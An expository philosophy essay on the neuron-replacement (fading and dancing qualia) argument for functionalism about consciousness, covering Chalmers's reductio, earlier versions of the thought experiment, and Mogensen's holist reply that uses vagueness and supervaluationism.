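# Phenomenal holism and the neuron-replacement argument for functionalism

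## Functionalism, biological theories and phenomenal holism

Functionalism about consciousness is the view that a system's experiences depend on its inputs, its outputs and how its parts affect one another, and that the material of the parts makes no difference of its own. If the view is right, a machine with silicon chips doing the work of neurons could have the same experiences as a person. According to biological theories of consciousness, experience requires living matter of some kind, usually nerve tissue, and a silicon copy of a brain might behave exactly like the original while experiencing nothing.

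One of the main arguments for functionalism is a thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that this would leave experience unchanged. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument for functionalism, then tries to show how a biological theorist can resist it. His reply relies on phenomenal holism, roughly the idea that the parts of an experience are conscious only because the whole is. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on how the parts of an ordinary person's experience relate to the whole.

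### Experience and functional organisation

A mental state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Seeing a red book and having a sore shoulder are phenomenally conscious states, but continuing to believe during dreamless sleep that Paris is in France presumably is not. Philosophers also call phenomenally conscious states "experiences", and they call the felt qualities of experiences "qualia".

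Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, follow Ned Block in distinguishing phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for verbal report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. The two kinds of consciousness nearly always occur together in everyday life, but access consciousness depends on what a state does, and an observer can test for it. In the replacement thought experiment, access consciousness stays the same by construction, and only phenomenal consciousness is in dispute.

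Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules for how those states change and determine the system's outputs. Each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the present states of all the components. The definition does not specify what the components are made of.

For example, a lamp controller might have two components, A and B, each of which can be on or off. A is on if someone was pressing a button the moment before, and otherwise off. B switches state if A was on the moment before, and otherwise stays as it was. The lamp is lit if B was on the moment before. An electrician could build this controller from relays. Two people with cards could also implement it. One would turn her card face up after each press of the button and face down otherwise. The other would flip his card whenever hers had been face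 up, and the lamp would follow his card. The relays and the card-turners have very little in common physically, but they have the same functional organisation.

If the relay lamp is lit while the card-turners' lamp is dark, the two systems still follow the same rules, but they are not functional isomorphs at that moment. Chalmers reserves the term for systems that share an organisation and are in corresponding states at the same time. He notes that without this condition, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organisation, although the twin certainly does not share his experiences.

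Whether two systems share a functional organisation depends on how finely they are described. At a coarse level, the brain's two hemispheres probably realise a simple two-component organisation, and at that level a brain might match a lamp controller. Chalmers therefore asks for a description fine enough to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do. He expects the level of single neurons to be fine enough for the brain, though a coarser one might also be. Two systems that match at such a level will behave alike in every situation and report their experiences in the same words.

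### What organisational invariance claims

Organisational invariance is Chalmers's principle that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences exactly like those of the original. This principle is the form of functionalism at issue in the replacement argument.

The principle rules out two things that critics of functionalism have thought possible. One is absent qualia, where an isomorph of a conscious person has no experience at all. Block imagined the population of China carrying out the functional organisation of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result; John Searle made a similar point with water pipes and wind machines. The other is inverted qualia, where the isomorph is conscious but has different experiences, so that it might see red things the way most people see blue ones. Chalmers answers the China case by pointing out that it seems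 just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and they do. He concludes that intuitions about strange systems lead to a stand-off, and he offers the replacement argument to break it.

Organisational invariance is a claim about natural possibility only. A situation is naturally possible if the laws of nature in our world allow it, and conceptually possible if one can describe it without contradiction. A message that travels faster than light is conceptually possible but, as far as physicists know, naturally impossible. Chalmers grants that isomorphs without experience are at least intelligible, and he thinks this may be enough to refute stronger kinds of functionalism, such as the view that having an experience simply is having a certain functional property. It does not count against his own principle, just as the intelligibility of a world without relativity does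 not count against Einstein's theory.

This makes the principle more modest than the word "functionalism" suggests to many philosophers. Chalmers separates the question of how strongly experience is tied to physical processes from the question of which physical properties it is tied to. Organisational invariance is compatible with the view that experience is nothing over and above a physical process, and also with the dualist view that experience is something further, connected to functional organisation by contingent laws.

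The principle is also a conditional claim. Some philosophers doubt that anything except neurons and their supporting cells could reproduce the brain's organisation in enough detail. Mogensen notes that the principle could be true even if they are right, since it concerns only what a silicon isomorph would experience if the laws of nature allowed one to exist.

### What counts as a biological theory

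A biological theory of consciousness holds that being conscious requires biological states. Such a theory can also require that the biological material be organised in a particular way. In the version Mogensen uses as his illustration, consciousness is a particular functional organisation of neural tissue, much as water is the liquid phase of H2O and not of just any drinkable, transparent stuff.

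Biological theorists usually name neurons as the material that matters for experience, but they do not need a claim that narrow. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, proposes the "biological requirement" that, in a world with our laws, nothing has an experience without having some biological state. A theorist who thought that living cells of another kind could support experience would accept this requirement but deny that neurons are necessary. Saad is looking for the claim on which biological objections to conscious machines depend, and he thinks the better-known candidates are too strong. He does not argue that the requirement is true.

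The strongest of these theories is that every experience is identical with a biological state. A weaker one is that every experience has a biological base. A base is a physical state that by law suffices for the experience and has no part that suffices by itself. A dualist can accept the second theory while rejecting the first. Saad also describes hybrid theories, on which the base is only partly biological. The rest might be a relation between the perceiver and the things perceived. All of these theories entail the biological requirement, although on the hybrid ones no biological state suffices for an experience.

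One kind of theory in Saad's catalogue partly reconciles the two camps. On a "tethering" view, an experience has a purely functional base, but the laws of nature tie that base to biology, for example because only a working brain can produce the required functional states. Someone who holds this view can accept both organisational invariance and the biological requirement, so the replacement argument doesn't challenge their position. The argument targets theorists who think that a silicon isomorph, if one were possible, would have no experience.

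Not every theory about the brain is a biological theory in this sense. According to Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when a brain-wide network of neurons makes it available to many other processes. Yet Mogensen points out that Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of the right architecture would not be conscious. Using brain research to assess the replacement argument requires care because, as Saad notes, a neural state and its function occur together in human beings. Even a perfect correlation between an experience and a neural state therefore leaves open whether the experience depends on the state itself or on its function.

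### Whole experiences and their parts

A woman reading in a garden sees a red book and, behind it, a green tree. She hears birds singing, feels slightly hungry, and has a sharp pain in one shoulder. Bayne and Chalmers begin with much the same example. Each of these experiences has its own character, but there is also something it is like for her to have the pain while hearing the birds, and something it is like to have all the experiences together. This all-inclusive experience is her total phenomenal state, or what it is like to be her at that moment.

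Bayne and Chalmers argue that the existence of such a state does not follow trivially from the fact that a person has several experiences. The same reasoning fails for beliefs, because a person can believe two things without ever putting them together, in which case no belief covers both. If experiences always combine into a further experience, that is a substantial fact about consciousness. They think it plausible that experiences must combine, but do not claim certainty.

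Atomists and holists disagree about how the total state relates to the experiences within it. In *The Quilt of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book on the unity of consciousness, Bayne (2010) describes atomists as holding that the total state consists of independently conscious units. Some atomists take a unit to be a single feature, such as a colour or a movement. Others take it to be everything a person sees at a given moment, or an object as she perceives it through several senses at once. Holists think there are no independently conscious units. On their view, the woman's pain and her hearing of the birds become conscious as components of the whole, so a researcher who wants to understand either should start with whatever produces the total state.

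A position on functionalism does not commit anyone to holism or atomism. Functionalists have written in both holist and atomist terms, and the views of the two most prominent figures in the present debate might surprise a newcomer. Chalmers accepts holism, with caveats. Block, whom Mogensen calls arguably the most prominent contemporary defender of a biological theory, favours an account of the brain that suits atomism.

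### Four claims under one name

Philosophers have used "holism" for several claims about experience. If the birds fall silent and nothing else in the garden changes, each claim implies something different about the pain in the woman's shoulder.

Timothy Sprigge, as Mogensen interprets him, held that the character of every part of an experience reflects the character of every other part. On this view, if someone is in pain while hearing birdsong and the birds stop, any pain she has afterwards must feel at least slightly different from the pain she had before.

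Mogensen reads Bayne as claiming that a particular experience, such as a pain, cannot belong to two different total states. On this reading, when the birdsong stops, a new pain replaces the old one. The new pain may feel no different, since Bayne accepts that many finely specified types of experience can recur in different total states.

Mogensen's own claim allows the very same pain to last through the change. He insists that the pain is conscious at any given time only because it is then part of a total phenomenal state. He compares it to a sound wave that passes from air into water and is only ever a disturbance in the medium it is passing through.

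Michael Tye goes further and denies that experiences have other experiences as parts. On his view, the woman has one experience, which first presents the pain and the birdsong together and then the pain without the birdsong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) represents Tye's view of an experience of two things as *E*(*o*₁, *o*₂), a single experience with two objects, and his opponents' view as *E*(*E*(*o*₁) *E*(*o*₂)), an experience that contains two others. Bayne is one of those opponents. In *Phenomenal Unity* (2010), an earlier chapter of the same book, he pictures experiences as nested like Russian dolls, so one can be a holist in his sense and still believe that experiences contain other experiences.

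Evidence against one of these claims need not count against the others. If the pain feels exactly the same with and without the birds, Sprigge is wrong, but Mogensen's claim is unaffected. If a single pain can survive the change, that counts against the claim Mogensen finds in Bayne, but his own version allows it. Mogensen's claim would be false if an experience belonged to a total state but did not owe its consciousness to any such whole. From here on, "phenomenal holism" without further qualification means Mogensen's claim.

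Mogensen's reply to the replacement argument needs only that claim, not the stronger ones. If atomists are right and the claim is false, the reply loses its support. This may not restore the replacement argument, however, because that argument assumes that conscious beings who are rational and paying attention generally judge their own experience correctly. Some of the evidence for atomism comes from theories on which activity in a small region of the brain can produce an experience that its subject cannot report, and Mogensen thinks those theories also cast doubt on this assumption.

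## The thought experiment: replacing neurons one at a time

### Early versions of the case

In 1980 John Searle argued that no computer program could produce understanding, because minds depend on causal powers that brains have and programs cannot supply. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, replied with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace more and more of your brain cells with chips, and each chip turns inputs into outputs just as the old cell did. Pylyshyn thought that if Searle was right, you would probably keep talking as you do now but at some stage stop meaning anything by your words. He found this hard to believe. Steven Savitt took up the idea in the same journal in 1982. Pylyshyn had asked only whether your words would still refer to anything, but later philosophers developed the case at length and applied it to experience.

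In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Zuboff describes a rich young man whose body is rotting away. Scientists keep his brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. After an accident splits the brain, they keep the halves in separate baths. Their successors go on dividing it until, ten centuries later, billions of people each look after a single neuron. Along the way, the scientists drop the normal conditions for having an experience one by one, such as the brain's parts being close together and causally influencing each other. They answer doubters by asking how the neurons could register the difference. When one keeper's neuron wears out, he replaces it with another of the same kind. This worries nobody, since metabolism replaces a neuron's matter anyway. He then reasons that one neuron of each type, firing once, could stand in for every neuron of that type in every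 experience. Each step looks harmless, but together they lead to an absurd conclusion, so anyone who argues from replacing one neuron to replacing all of them has to say which conditions must stay fixed, and why.

Cuda (1985) aimed his version at people like Searle, who think that the mind is physical but reject functionalism because it implies that brain simulators made of water pipes would have conscious states. In a series of operations, surgeons remove the neurons of a man called Fred one at a time. Homunculi, tiny people who know a lot about neurophysiology, do the missing neurons' work using devices that can read and change a neuron's state.

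Searle discussed silicon replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Chalmers published his own version in 1995, acknowledging all of these predecessors except Zuboff, and presented it again in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He concentrated on the systems in the middle of the series and what their experience could be like.

### From one replacement to all of them

The simplest argument from the case is by induction. The replacement series begins with Dave, a normal person, and ends with Robot, his all-silicon isomorph. Dave is conscious. If any system in the series is conscious, so is the next one, which differs from it by a single neuron. Therefore Robot is conscious.

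But the same reasoning would show that one grain of sand is a heap, since a million grains make a heap and removing a single grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. This is the sorites paradox, and it is a good reason to distrust any argument that depends only on each step being too small to matter.

Zuboff's argument in *What Is a Mind?* is close to the inductive form, but it does not rely on small steps. He imagines that a gadget of wires and transistors replaces a whole chunk of your brain while keeping the same causal relations with everything around it. The parts of the brain that control speech and behaviour receive the same signals as before, so you will speak and behave as you would have anyway. Zuboff argues that if the gadget could make things look different, you might say so. But what you say cannot change in this case, so he concludes that things must look the same. The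 same reasoning then applies to every further chunk.

In one of Zuboff's examples, a mad surgeon works overnight to replace the left half of your visual cortex, which processes the right side of the visual field. All the next day you treat the two sides as looking alike. Zuboff thinks it absurd to suppose that everything on the right looked radically abnormal while you went on thinking and talking as if nothing had happened. A change in experience that did not affect your functioning would have to be systematic, extending to visual memory, imagination and the other side of the visual field, all of which the surgeon left alone. A partial change would therefore clash with the rest of your experience, and you would be unable to react to the clash.

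This is a good reason to doubt that experience changes piecemeal, but it doesn't cover every step of the series. As Zuboff says, an absence of experience that made no functional difference would have to be total. If a late replacement ended all experience at once, no experience would remain to create a conflict. Zuboff's only reply to that possibility is his more general claim that experience cannot change unless speech and behaviour could change too, which a biological theorist will deny. Chalmers defends organisational invariance only as a law of nature, but Zuboff makes the stronger claim that sameness of function logically determines sameness of experience, and that we can know this without investigation.

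### The argument as a reductio

Chalmers begins by assuming the view he wants to refute, that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience. He then looks for an implausible consequence of that assumption.

The normal person in the thought experiment is at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Fans are shouting, the place smells of junk food, and he has a throbbing headache. He is Chalmers himself in Chalmers's version and Dave in Mogensen's. Robot takes in the same inputs and behaves the same way, but by assumption experiences nothing.

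In the first system after Dave, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital form, and convert its output back. In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and a digital connection between them makes the transducers at that junction unnecessary. As the silicon regions grow, biochemical mechanisms remain only at their edges, and eventually none play any essential part. If glia, the brain's supporting cells, contribute to how the system works, chips replace those as well. Joe is a system about halfway through the series.

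The argument then runs as follows:

1. Robot is a functional isomorph of Dave and has no experience. (This is the assumption to be refuted.)
2. A series of systems connects Dave to Robot. Neighbouring systems differ only slightly, and every system in the series is a functional isomorph of Dave.
3. If Dave is conscious and Robot is not, experience either disappears suddenly at some step or fades along the series.
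4. Experience does not disappear suddenly at one small step.
5. If experience fades, then Joe is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
6. No conscious, rational being who is paying attention is so thoroughly wrong about its own experience.
7. Therefore Robot has experience after all, and the initial assumption is false.

Chalmers denies that this is a sorites argument. He says a sorites gets its force from ignoring borderline cases, whereas he accepts that there might be a continuum between full experience and none, and argues separately that the intermediate systems are impossible. According to Mogensen, Chalmers takes gradual fading seriously and so seems to allow that one small replacement could take a system from very faint experience to none. Chalmers therefore does not use the principle that if one system in the series is conscious, the next must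 be too.

Chalmers does not offer the argument as a proof, because it rests on two judgements about what is plausible given the laws of nature. These are that consciousness would not suddenly disappear and that the subject would not be massively mistaken about their own experience. Someone can keep the initial assumption by rejecting either judgement. Chalmers compares the thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, which brought out the difficulties of each interpretation of quantum mechanics without settling which was correct.

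The argument also applies to much stranger systems than Robot. Tiny homunculi, rather than chips, could replace the neurons, producing something like Ned Block's organised population of China. The homunculi could then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one of them did all the work. Chalmers accepts that the system would have experiences if its causal organisation survived, even among marks on paper, although the homunculus would not be the one having them. A reader who finds this harder to believe than anything about Joe can conclude that one of the argument's premises is false, but would still have to say which one.

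### Fading or sudden disappearance

In Chalmers's version, experience must either disappear suddenly or fade. He counts it as sudden disappearance even if Joe's experience keeps all its brightness and distinctions between shades until very late in the series, because those distinctions would then all vanish together. Joe would hardly be mistaken about anything before that point, but his experience would still end in a jump. To disappear without one, experience has to lose its brightness and detail first, and the systems that have lost them will still claim to have them.

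Chalmers pictures the loss as a change from bright red to a tepid pink. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), doubts that this is the best picture of fading. A pink experience differs from a red one in what it presents, but it need not be any less of an experience. Nick Bostrom has proposed a kind of fading in which Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. If that were right, Joe would not be mistaken about what his experience is like. Mogensen replies that Bostrom must still explain the rest of the series. If the quality of experience always stays the same as its quantity decreases, Robot is conscious. If the quality stays the same only until the last step, vivid experience disappears suddenly at that step.

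Mogensen's own response is that the series need not contain either a sudden loss or a fading of consciousness, because it can be vague whether an intermediate system is conscious at all.

### Could experience vanish at one step?

If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could end an entire field of vivid experience. Chalmers thinks any point at which this happened, whether after half of the neurons had been replaced or a quarter, would be arbitrary. If surgeons replaced parts of neurons instead, swapping a few molecules would end the experience. He says that in all known fundamental laws, one magnitude depends continuously on another. Sudden disappearance would require what he calls a brute discontinuity, a jump that no finer process explains.

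In 1995 he added that an experimenter could switch back and forth between a neuron and its silicon replacement, making a field of experience blink on and off at will. Mogensen finds this less troubling than it sounds, because some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience consists of discrete frames with gaps between them. If so, it is no surprise that nobody notices the gaps, since nobody is conscious during them. The objection about natural laws doesn't depend on the blinking example.

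Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, challenge that objection. They think philosophers are too quick to assume that an abrupt change in one thing must come from an abrupt change in whatever it depends on. A process may obey perfectly continuous equations, yet what usually matters in describing it is where it settles, and the settling point can change abruptly. In their model, *H* measures how vivid a person's experience is, and *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. Vividness changes over time according to the equation

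d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

Vividness can settle only where the right-hand side is zero. One solution is *H* = 0, or no experience. When *L* is greater than −1/4, there is also a stable positive solution, given by *H*² = (1 + √(1 + 4*L*))/2. (The important values of *L* are negative, so it must be a rescaled measure rather than a plain count of neurons.) Vividness settles at about 1.41 when *L* = 2, at 1 when *L* = 0, and at about 0.71 when *L* = −1/4. Below −1/4 there is no positive solution, so vividness can settle only at zero. An arbitrarily small loss of neurons can therefore make the difference between fairly vivid experience and none.

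Chalmers had already considered such nonlinear systems in a footnote in the 1995 paper. He replied that their dependence is still continuous, so there will be intermediate cases with intermediate values, and these would be cases of fading. He also claimed that no combination of continuous processes could produce a discontinuity. That claim is too strong, because the value at which *H* settles jumps from 0.71 to 0 although every term in the equation is continuous. Sebastián and Martínez are right that an abrupt difference between two neighbouring systems in the series would not by itself require a discontinuity in fundamental law.

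Mogensen nevertheless rejects the model as a defence of sudden disappearance. He says that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows an equation like this one, and argue only that nobody should assume it does not. He adds that vividness in the model still passes through every value as it falls to zero, and that without further assumptions we cannot tell whether the fall is quick or slow. The equation implies that the smaller the step past the critical value, the longer vividness stays near 0.71 before it drops. During the fall, the subject would be like Joe, with dwindling experience but unchanged reports. The model also includes some ordinary fading, since a person who started at *L* = 2 would lose half of the original vividness before reaching the critical value.

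Mogensen considers a revised version in which a person is conscious only while some variable is at a stable equilibrium. Stability changes abruptly, and he suggests that it is not a magnitude, so its abrupt change would be compatible with Chalmers's claim about laws. But the variable could not be vividness, since any vividness above zero already implies experience, and Mogensen cannot see what else it could be. Brains may well contain tipping points, but a tipping point in brain activity would normally change how the brain works, and the replacements leave that unchanged. The biological theorist would need a process that is sensitive to the amount of neural tissue but does not affect the system's causal organisation. No one has proposed a candidate, so the model explains how consciousness could disappear suddenly but does not make this likely.

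### Joe's mistakes and Searle's patient

If experience fades, Joe sees pink where Dave sees bright red. Many shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe, who hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as only a mild twinge. Yet his visual system discriminates wavelengths of light as finely as Dave's. He exclaims about the brilliant uniforms and may complain about the noise. If judging is a matter of functioning in a certain way, Joe also judges that his experience is vivid, and he cannot find out that he is wrong.

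Experience also fades in ordinary life, as when a person falls asleep, but Chalmers points out that functioning fades along with it. A drowsy person does not usually believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs presumably have a less rich experience of colour than people do, but they are also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's experience, by contrast, would have faded while everything else about him worked as well as before. Chalmers presents the introspective accuracy premise as a generalisation from familiar cases. He sets aside patients who deny their own blindness, on the grounds that their reasoning is impaired. Several philosophers have attacked the premise directly, but Searle described a kind of fading that is consistent with it.

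Searle imagines that as doctors put silicon into your failing brain, your field of experience shrinks but your outward behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." If the process continues, your experience shrinks to nothing and your behaviour still doesn't change. You know exactly what is happening to your experience, but that knowledge has no influence on what you say.

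Chalmers argues that nothing in the system could support these new beliefs. The patient has supposedly acquired the belief that he cannot see, a desire to cry out, and a feeling of amazement. Unless beliefs are entirely independent of the physical world, something in the workings of the system should correspond to them, even if it never shows in behaviour. But the patient's system is working exactly as it would have without the silicon. His remaining neurons are a subset of the ones that would have supported his usual thoughts, and they are doing what they would have done anyway. The chips cannot support the new beliefs either, at least for someone like Searle. Chalmers grants that replacing neurons with silicon might conceivably change a few experiences from red to blue, but he finds it far less credible that it could replace the thought that this is a nice basketball game with the thought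 that one is trapped in a horror film.

This reply doesn't assume functionalism about experience, though it does assume that a new belief requires some change in how a system works. Searle could object that replacing neurons with chips has changed the patient physically. He would then have to say that the same neurons, firing in the same pattern, support contentment when their neighbours are cells and horror when their neighbours are chips. Chalmers calls a rule like that arbitrary, and it is hard to see why a biological theorist would accept it. Someone who thinks that belief and experience both require living tissue should expect the patient to lose both, much as meaning disappears in Pylyshyn's case. That view gives no reason to expect accurate new beliefs to replace the old ones. It would, however, raise the question of whether Joe really judges anything, and therefore whether he is mistaken.

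### Whether silicon could do a neuron's job

Searle also considered that the operation might leave the patient paralysed or otherwise impaired. Chalmers replies that this case is irrelevant, because organisational invariance concerns only systems that keep the original functional organisation. He says the same about the suggestion that neurons do something no computation can reproduce. If silicon cannot copy a neuron's function, a silicon isomorph is impossible and the principle does not apply.

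Mogensen cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao on the wider doubt that anything except neurons and their supporting cells could reproduce the brain's organisation. Organisational invariance can be true even if this doubt is justified too, because it is a conditional claim, just as a law about how a metal behaves at some temperature can hold even if nothing ever reaches that temperature. But in that case the principle wouldn't apply to any actual machine. A functionalist who hopes to show that some silicon system could be conscious therefore also needs evidence that silicon can reproduce the brain's organisation, which the replacement argument doesn't supply.

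Another objection is that even if someone could build an entire silicon brain, a chip might never work in the middle of living tissue, for instance because it wouldn't fit. Robot would then be possible, but Joe and the other intermediate systems the argument depends on would not. Chalmers sees no reason in principle why a prosthetic neuron should be impossible, given that people already have prosthetic limbs. He also argues that gradual replacement must surely be possible between some pairs of systems. It would be arbitrary to accept organisational invariance for those pairs and deny it for all others. Mogensen notes that the replaced parts could also be smaller than neurons, and perhaps larger, provided that the system kept the same behavioural capacities. The practical obstacles therefore don't refute the conditional principle. To refute it, biological theorists have to challenge what Chalmers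 says about the intermediate systems.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some experience, and Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers gives a second argument, the dancing qualia argument. Assume that Dave and his silicon isomorph have different colour experiences, and compare the systems at every tenth of the way along the series. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although at most a tenth of their parts differ. For simplicity, suppose that Dave is one of the two and sees red, and that the other sees blue. Surgeons copy the silicon circuit that distinguishes the other system from Dave and install the copy in Dave's head as a backup, with a switch that transfers control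 between his own neural circuit and the silicon one. When someone flips the switch, Dave becomes like the other system in all relevant respects, so the apple he is looking at changes from red to blue in his experience. If they flip it repeatedly, the colours dance before his eyes. But his functional organisation is the same as it would have been without the switch, so he notices nothing, even if he is paying full attention. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible and concludes that isomorphs have the same experiences.

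People often fail to notice large changes in a scene, which might make Dave's failure look less strange. Sebastián rejects this comparison in an earlier paper, *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, because people can detect such changes once they know what to attend to, whereas Dave could stare at the apple while someone flipped the switch and still notice nothing. Schwitzgebel raises a smaller difficulty that matters more to a holist. Dave with a switch and a spare circuit is arguably no longer an isomorph of Dave without them. If experience depends on the whole system and not just on local parts, the extra equipment might itself affect his experience.

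In 1995, Chalmers considered dancing qualia the more powerful of his two arguments. He thought it also worked against absent qualia, because a switch could make an experience alternate between vivid and tepid. Mogensen reports that by 2010 Chalmers ranked the fading qualia argument higher. In any case, the dancing version was meant to strengthen the conclusion that experience doesn't fade along the series, and Mogensen's reply to the replacement argument doesn't require experience to fade.

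## The holist reply: experience that becomes indeterminate as a whole

According to Chalmers, the biological theorist must say that experience either vanishes at one small step in the replacement series or fades while Joe goes on describing it as vivid. Mogensen argues that neither has to happen. On his account, as chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear whether Joe has the vivid experience of the basketball game that Dave has, but Joe never has a dimmer or otherwise different experience instead.

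### The same pattern in different material

There is evidence that when a person is conscious of something, widely separated groups of neurons work in synchrony, exchange information and jointly encode one coherent picture of the scene. Dehaene calls this "a coherent brain-scale assembly". Mogensen suggests that a biological theorist could identify Dave's experience of the game, *E*, with one such pattern of brain activity, *N*. An experience that clearly differed from *E*, such as one of muddy browns and muffled shouting, would then be a clearly different brain-wide pattern.

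Surgeons now begin replacing Dave's neurons with chips. Each chip does what the old neuron did, so the material changes but the pattern of activity across the whole system keeps its form. It never becomes the pattern that would be an experience of muddy browns. Early in the series, the activity in the system's head is plainly brain activity, and at the end it is plainly activity in a silicon machine. Somewhere in the middle, neither description is clearly right. Knowing more about the system wouldn't help, because our use of the word "brain" doesn't fix exactly how much of an active network has to be nerve tissue.

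At the start of the series, it is determinate (definitely true) that the system has *E*. By the time the surgeons reach Joe, it is indeterminate whether the system has *E*, but still determinate that it has no other experience, so it is indeterminate whether Joe is conscious at all. Towards the end, it becomes determinate that the system has neither *E* nor any other experience.

Mogensen compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny pieces of bronze with gold without altering its shape. After enough replacements, it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze on the pedestal, and therefore whether there is a bronze of Aristotle, but there is certainly no bronze of any other philosopher.

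In an earlier version of the article, from March 2024, Mogensen explained that he used "brain activity" loosely, to mean activity in tissue composed of neurons, glia and the like. In a stricter sense, brain tissue must also be organised to play a particular role in an animal's nervous system. The loose sense depends on composition, which is what the surgeons are changing. A theorist who thinks experience requires living material of some kind, but not necessarily neurons, can give the same reply with "biological" in place of "brain".

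If *E* is identical to *N*, so that Dave's experience simply is a pattern of brain activity, then any unclarity about whether that activity is present is also unclarity about whether the experience is. Mogensen's argument strictly needs only the weaker claim that, determinately, a system has *E* if and only if it has *N*. A dualist who holds a biological theory could accept that too, but would then need a law of nature connecting experience to something as loosely bounded as "brain activity", and it is hard to see how such a law would apply to Joe. The reply therefore suits materialist biological theorists much better than dualist ones.

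### Drawing the line in every acceptable place

A critic might suspect that talk of indeterminacy only hides the step at which experience ends. Mogensen answers with supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. On this theory, a vague word can be made precise in many ways that fit how people use it, called acceptable sharpenings. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

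Suppose "brain activity" has just five acceptable sharpenings, each requiring a different minimum share of the active network to be neural: 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60 per cent. A system has *E* on a given sharpening if its activity counts as brain activity on it. Some versions of supervaluationism also let sentences be more or less true, depending on how many sharpenings they are true on.

| Neural share of the network | Cut-offs the system meets | "This system has *E*" |
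|---|---|---|
| 65% | all five | true |
| 57% | 40, 45, 50, 55 | indeterminate, true on four of five |
| 52% | 40, 45, 50 | indeterminate, true on three of five |
| 47% | 40, 45 | indeterminate, true on two of five |
| 42% | 40 | indeterminate, true on one of five |
| 35% | none | false |

Let Joe be the system at 52 per cent. It is neither true nor false that Joe has *E*. As the neural share falls, the claim that the system has *E* becomes less true by degrees, and nothing fades in any other sense. On the three sharpenings on which Joe has an experience, that experience is exactly as bright and loud as Dave's.

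Suppose that each step of the series lowers the neural share by one percentage point. On the 40 per cent cut-off, the system at 40 per cent has *E* and the system at 39 per cent does not. On the 45 per cent cut-off, the change comes between 45 and 44. The change comes somewhere on every acceptable cut-off, so the sentence "some step is the last conscious one" is true on all five and therefore true. But no claim that a particular step is the last conscious one is true on all five. "The system at 50 per cent has *E* and the one at 49 does not" is true on only one cut-off, and the same claim about 52 and 51 is true on none.

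This result strikes many people as strange, and it bears on Chalmers's dilemma. Mogensen says that qualia don't suddenly disappear, in the sense that no particular step is truly described as one where *E* disappears. He also admits that a supervaluationist has to accept that there is some such step. This admission may be less damaging than it sounds, because Chalmers objected to sudden disappearance on the grounds that it would require a jump in the laws of nature, and in this example nothing in nature jumps between 50 and 49 per cent. The mixture of cells and chips changes slowly, and there are several equally good ways of using a word. But this will satisfy only someone who already accepts that experience is nothing over and above brain activity. Anyone else will say that whether Joe hears the crowd can't depend on how people choose to make a word precise.

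(The example is too tidy in one respect. With exactly five cut-offs, there is a sharp line at 60 per cent, where it stops being determinate that the system is conscious. Real vague words don't come with a list of acceptable sharpenings, and it is usually vague which sharpenings are acceptable, so that line would blur as well.)

The same method shows that Joe's case is consistent with the introspective accuracy premise, the claim that rational, attentive conscious beings generally judge their own experience correctly. Joe says that the uniforms look brilliant. On the 40, 45 and 50 per cent cut-offs, he is conscious and the uniforms do look brilliant to him, so he is right. On the 55 and 60 per cent cut-offs, he has no experience, so the premise, which is about conscious beings, doesn't apply to him. Chalmers's argument depends on the series containing a subject who is both conscious and wrong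 about how things look, but Joe is not such a subject on any cut-off.

Joe may still insist that he is definitely conscious, and he would be wrong about this one thing. Mogensen is not troubled by this, because Robot makes the same claim, and anyone who takes Robot's lack of experience seriously has already accepted that the claim can be false. Chalmers also presents his premise as a generalisation from observed cases, but nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of indeterminate consciousness.

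### If vague words have hidden boundaries

Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, reject all of this. They think that "bald" and "heap" have sharp boundaries, but that we can't know where they are. If they are right, "brain activity" has a sharp boundary too, and replacing one particular neuron takes a system across it. Dave's vivid experience then disappears completely at that step, which is what Chalmers called a brute discontinuity.

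Mogensen accepts the consequence and argues that it isn't absurd. Imagine writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil on line after line, pressing a little more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The writing gets fainter, but every line that still contains a sentence describes equally bright socks. The pencil marks are the vehicle that carries the content. They degrade gradually, while the content stays the same until there is no longer a vehicle to carry it.

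Experiences have content as well. Dave's experience presents a yellow triangle of fabric on a player's jersey, though presumably the experience is not itself yellow or triangular. In the replacement series, the vehicle is the pattern of brain activity, which degrades as silicon replaces nerve tissue. Joe's experience is like a faint copy of the sentence because it still presents the same bright jersey as Dave's. At some later step, there is no longer an experience. A system beyond that step might still represent the jersey without being conscious of it.

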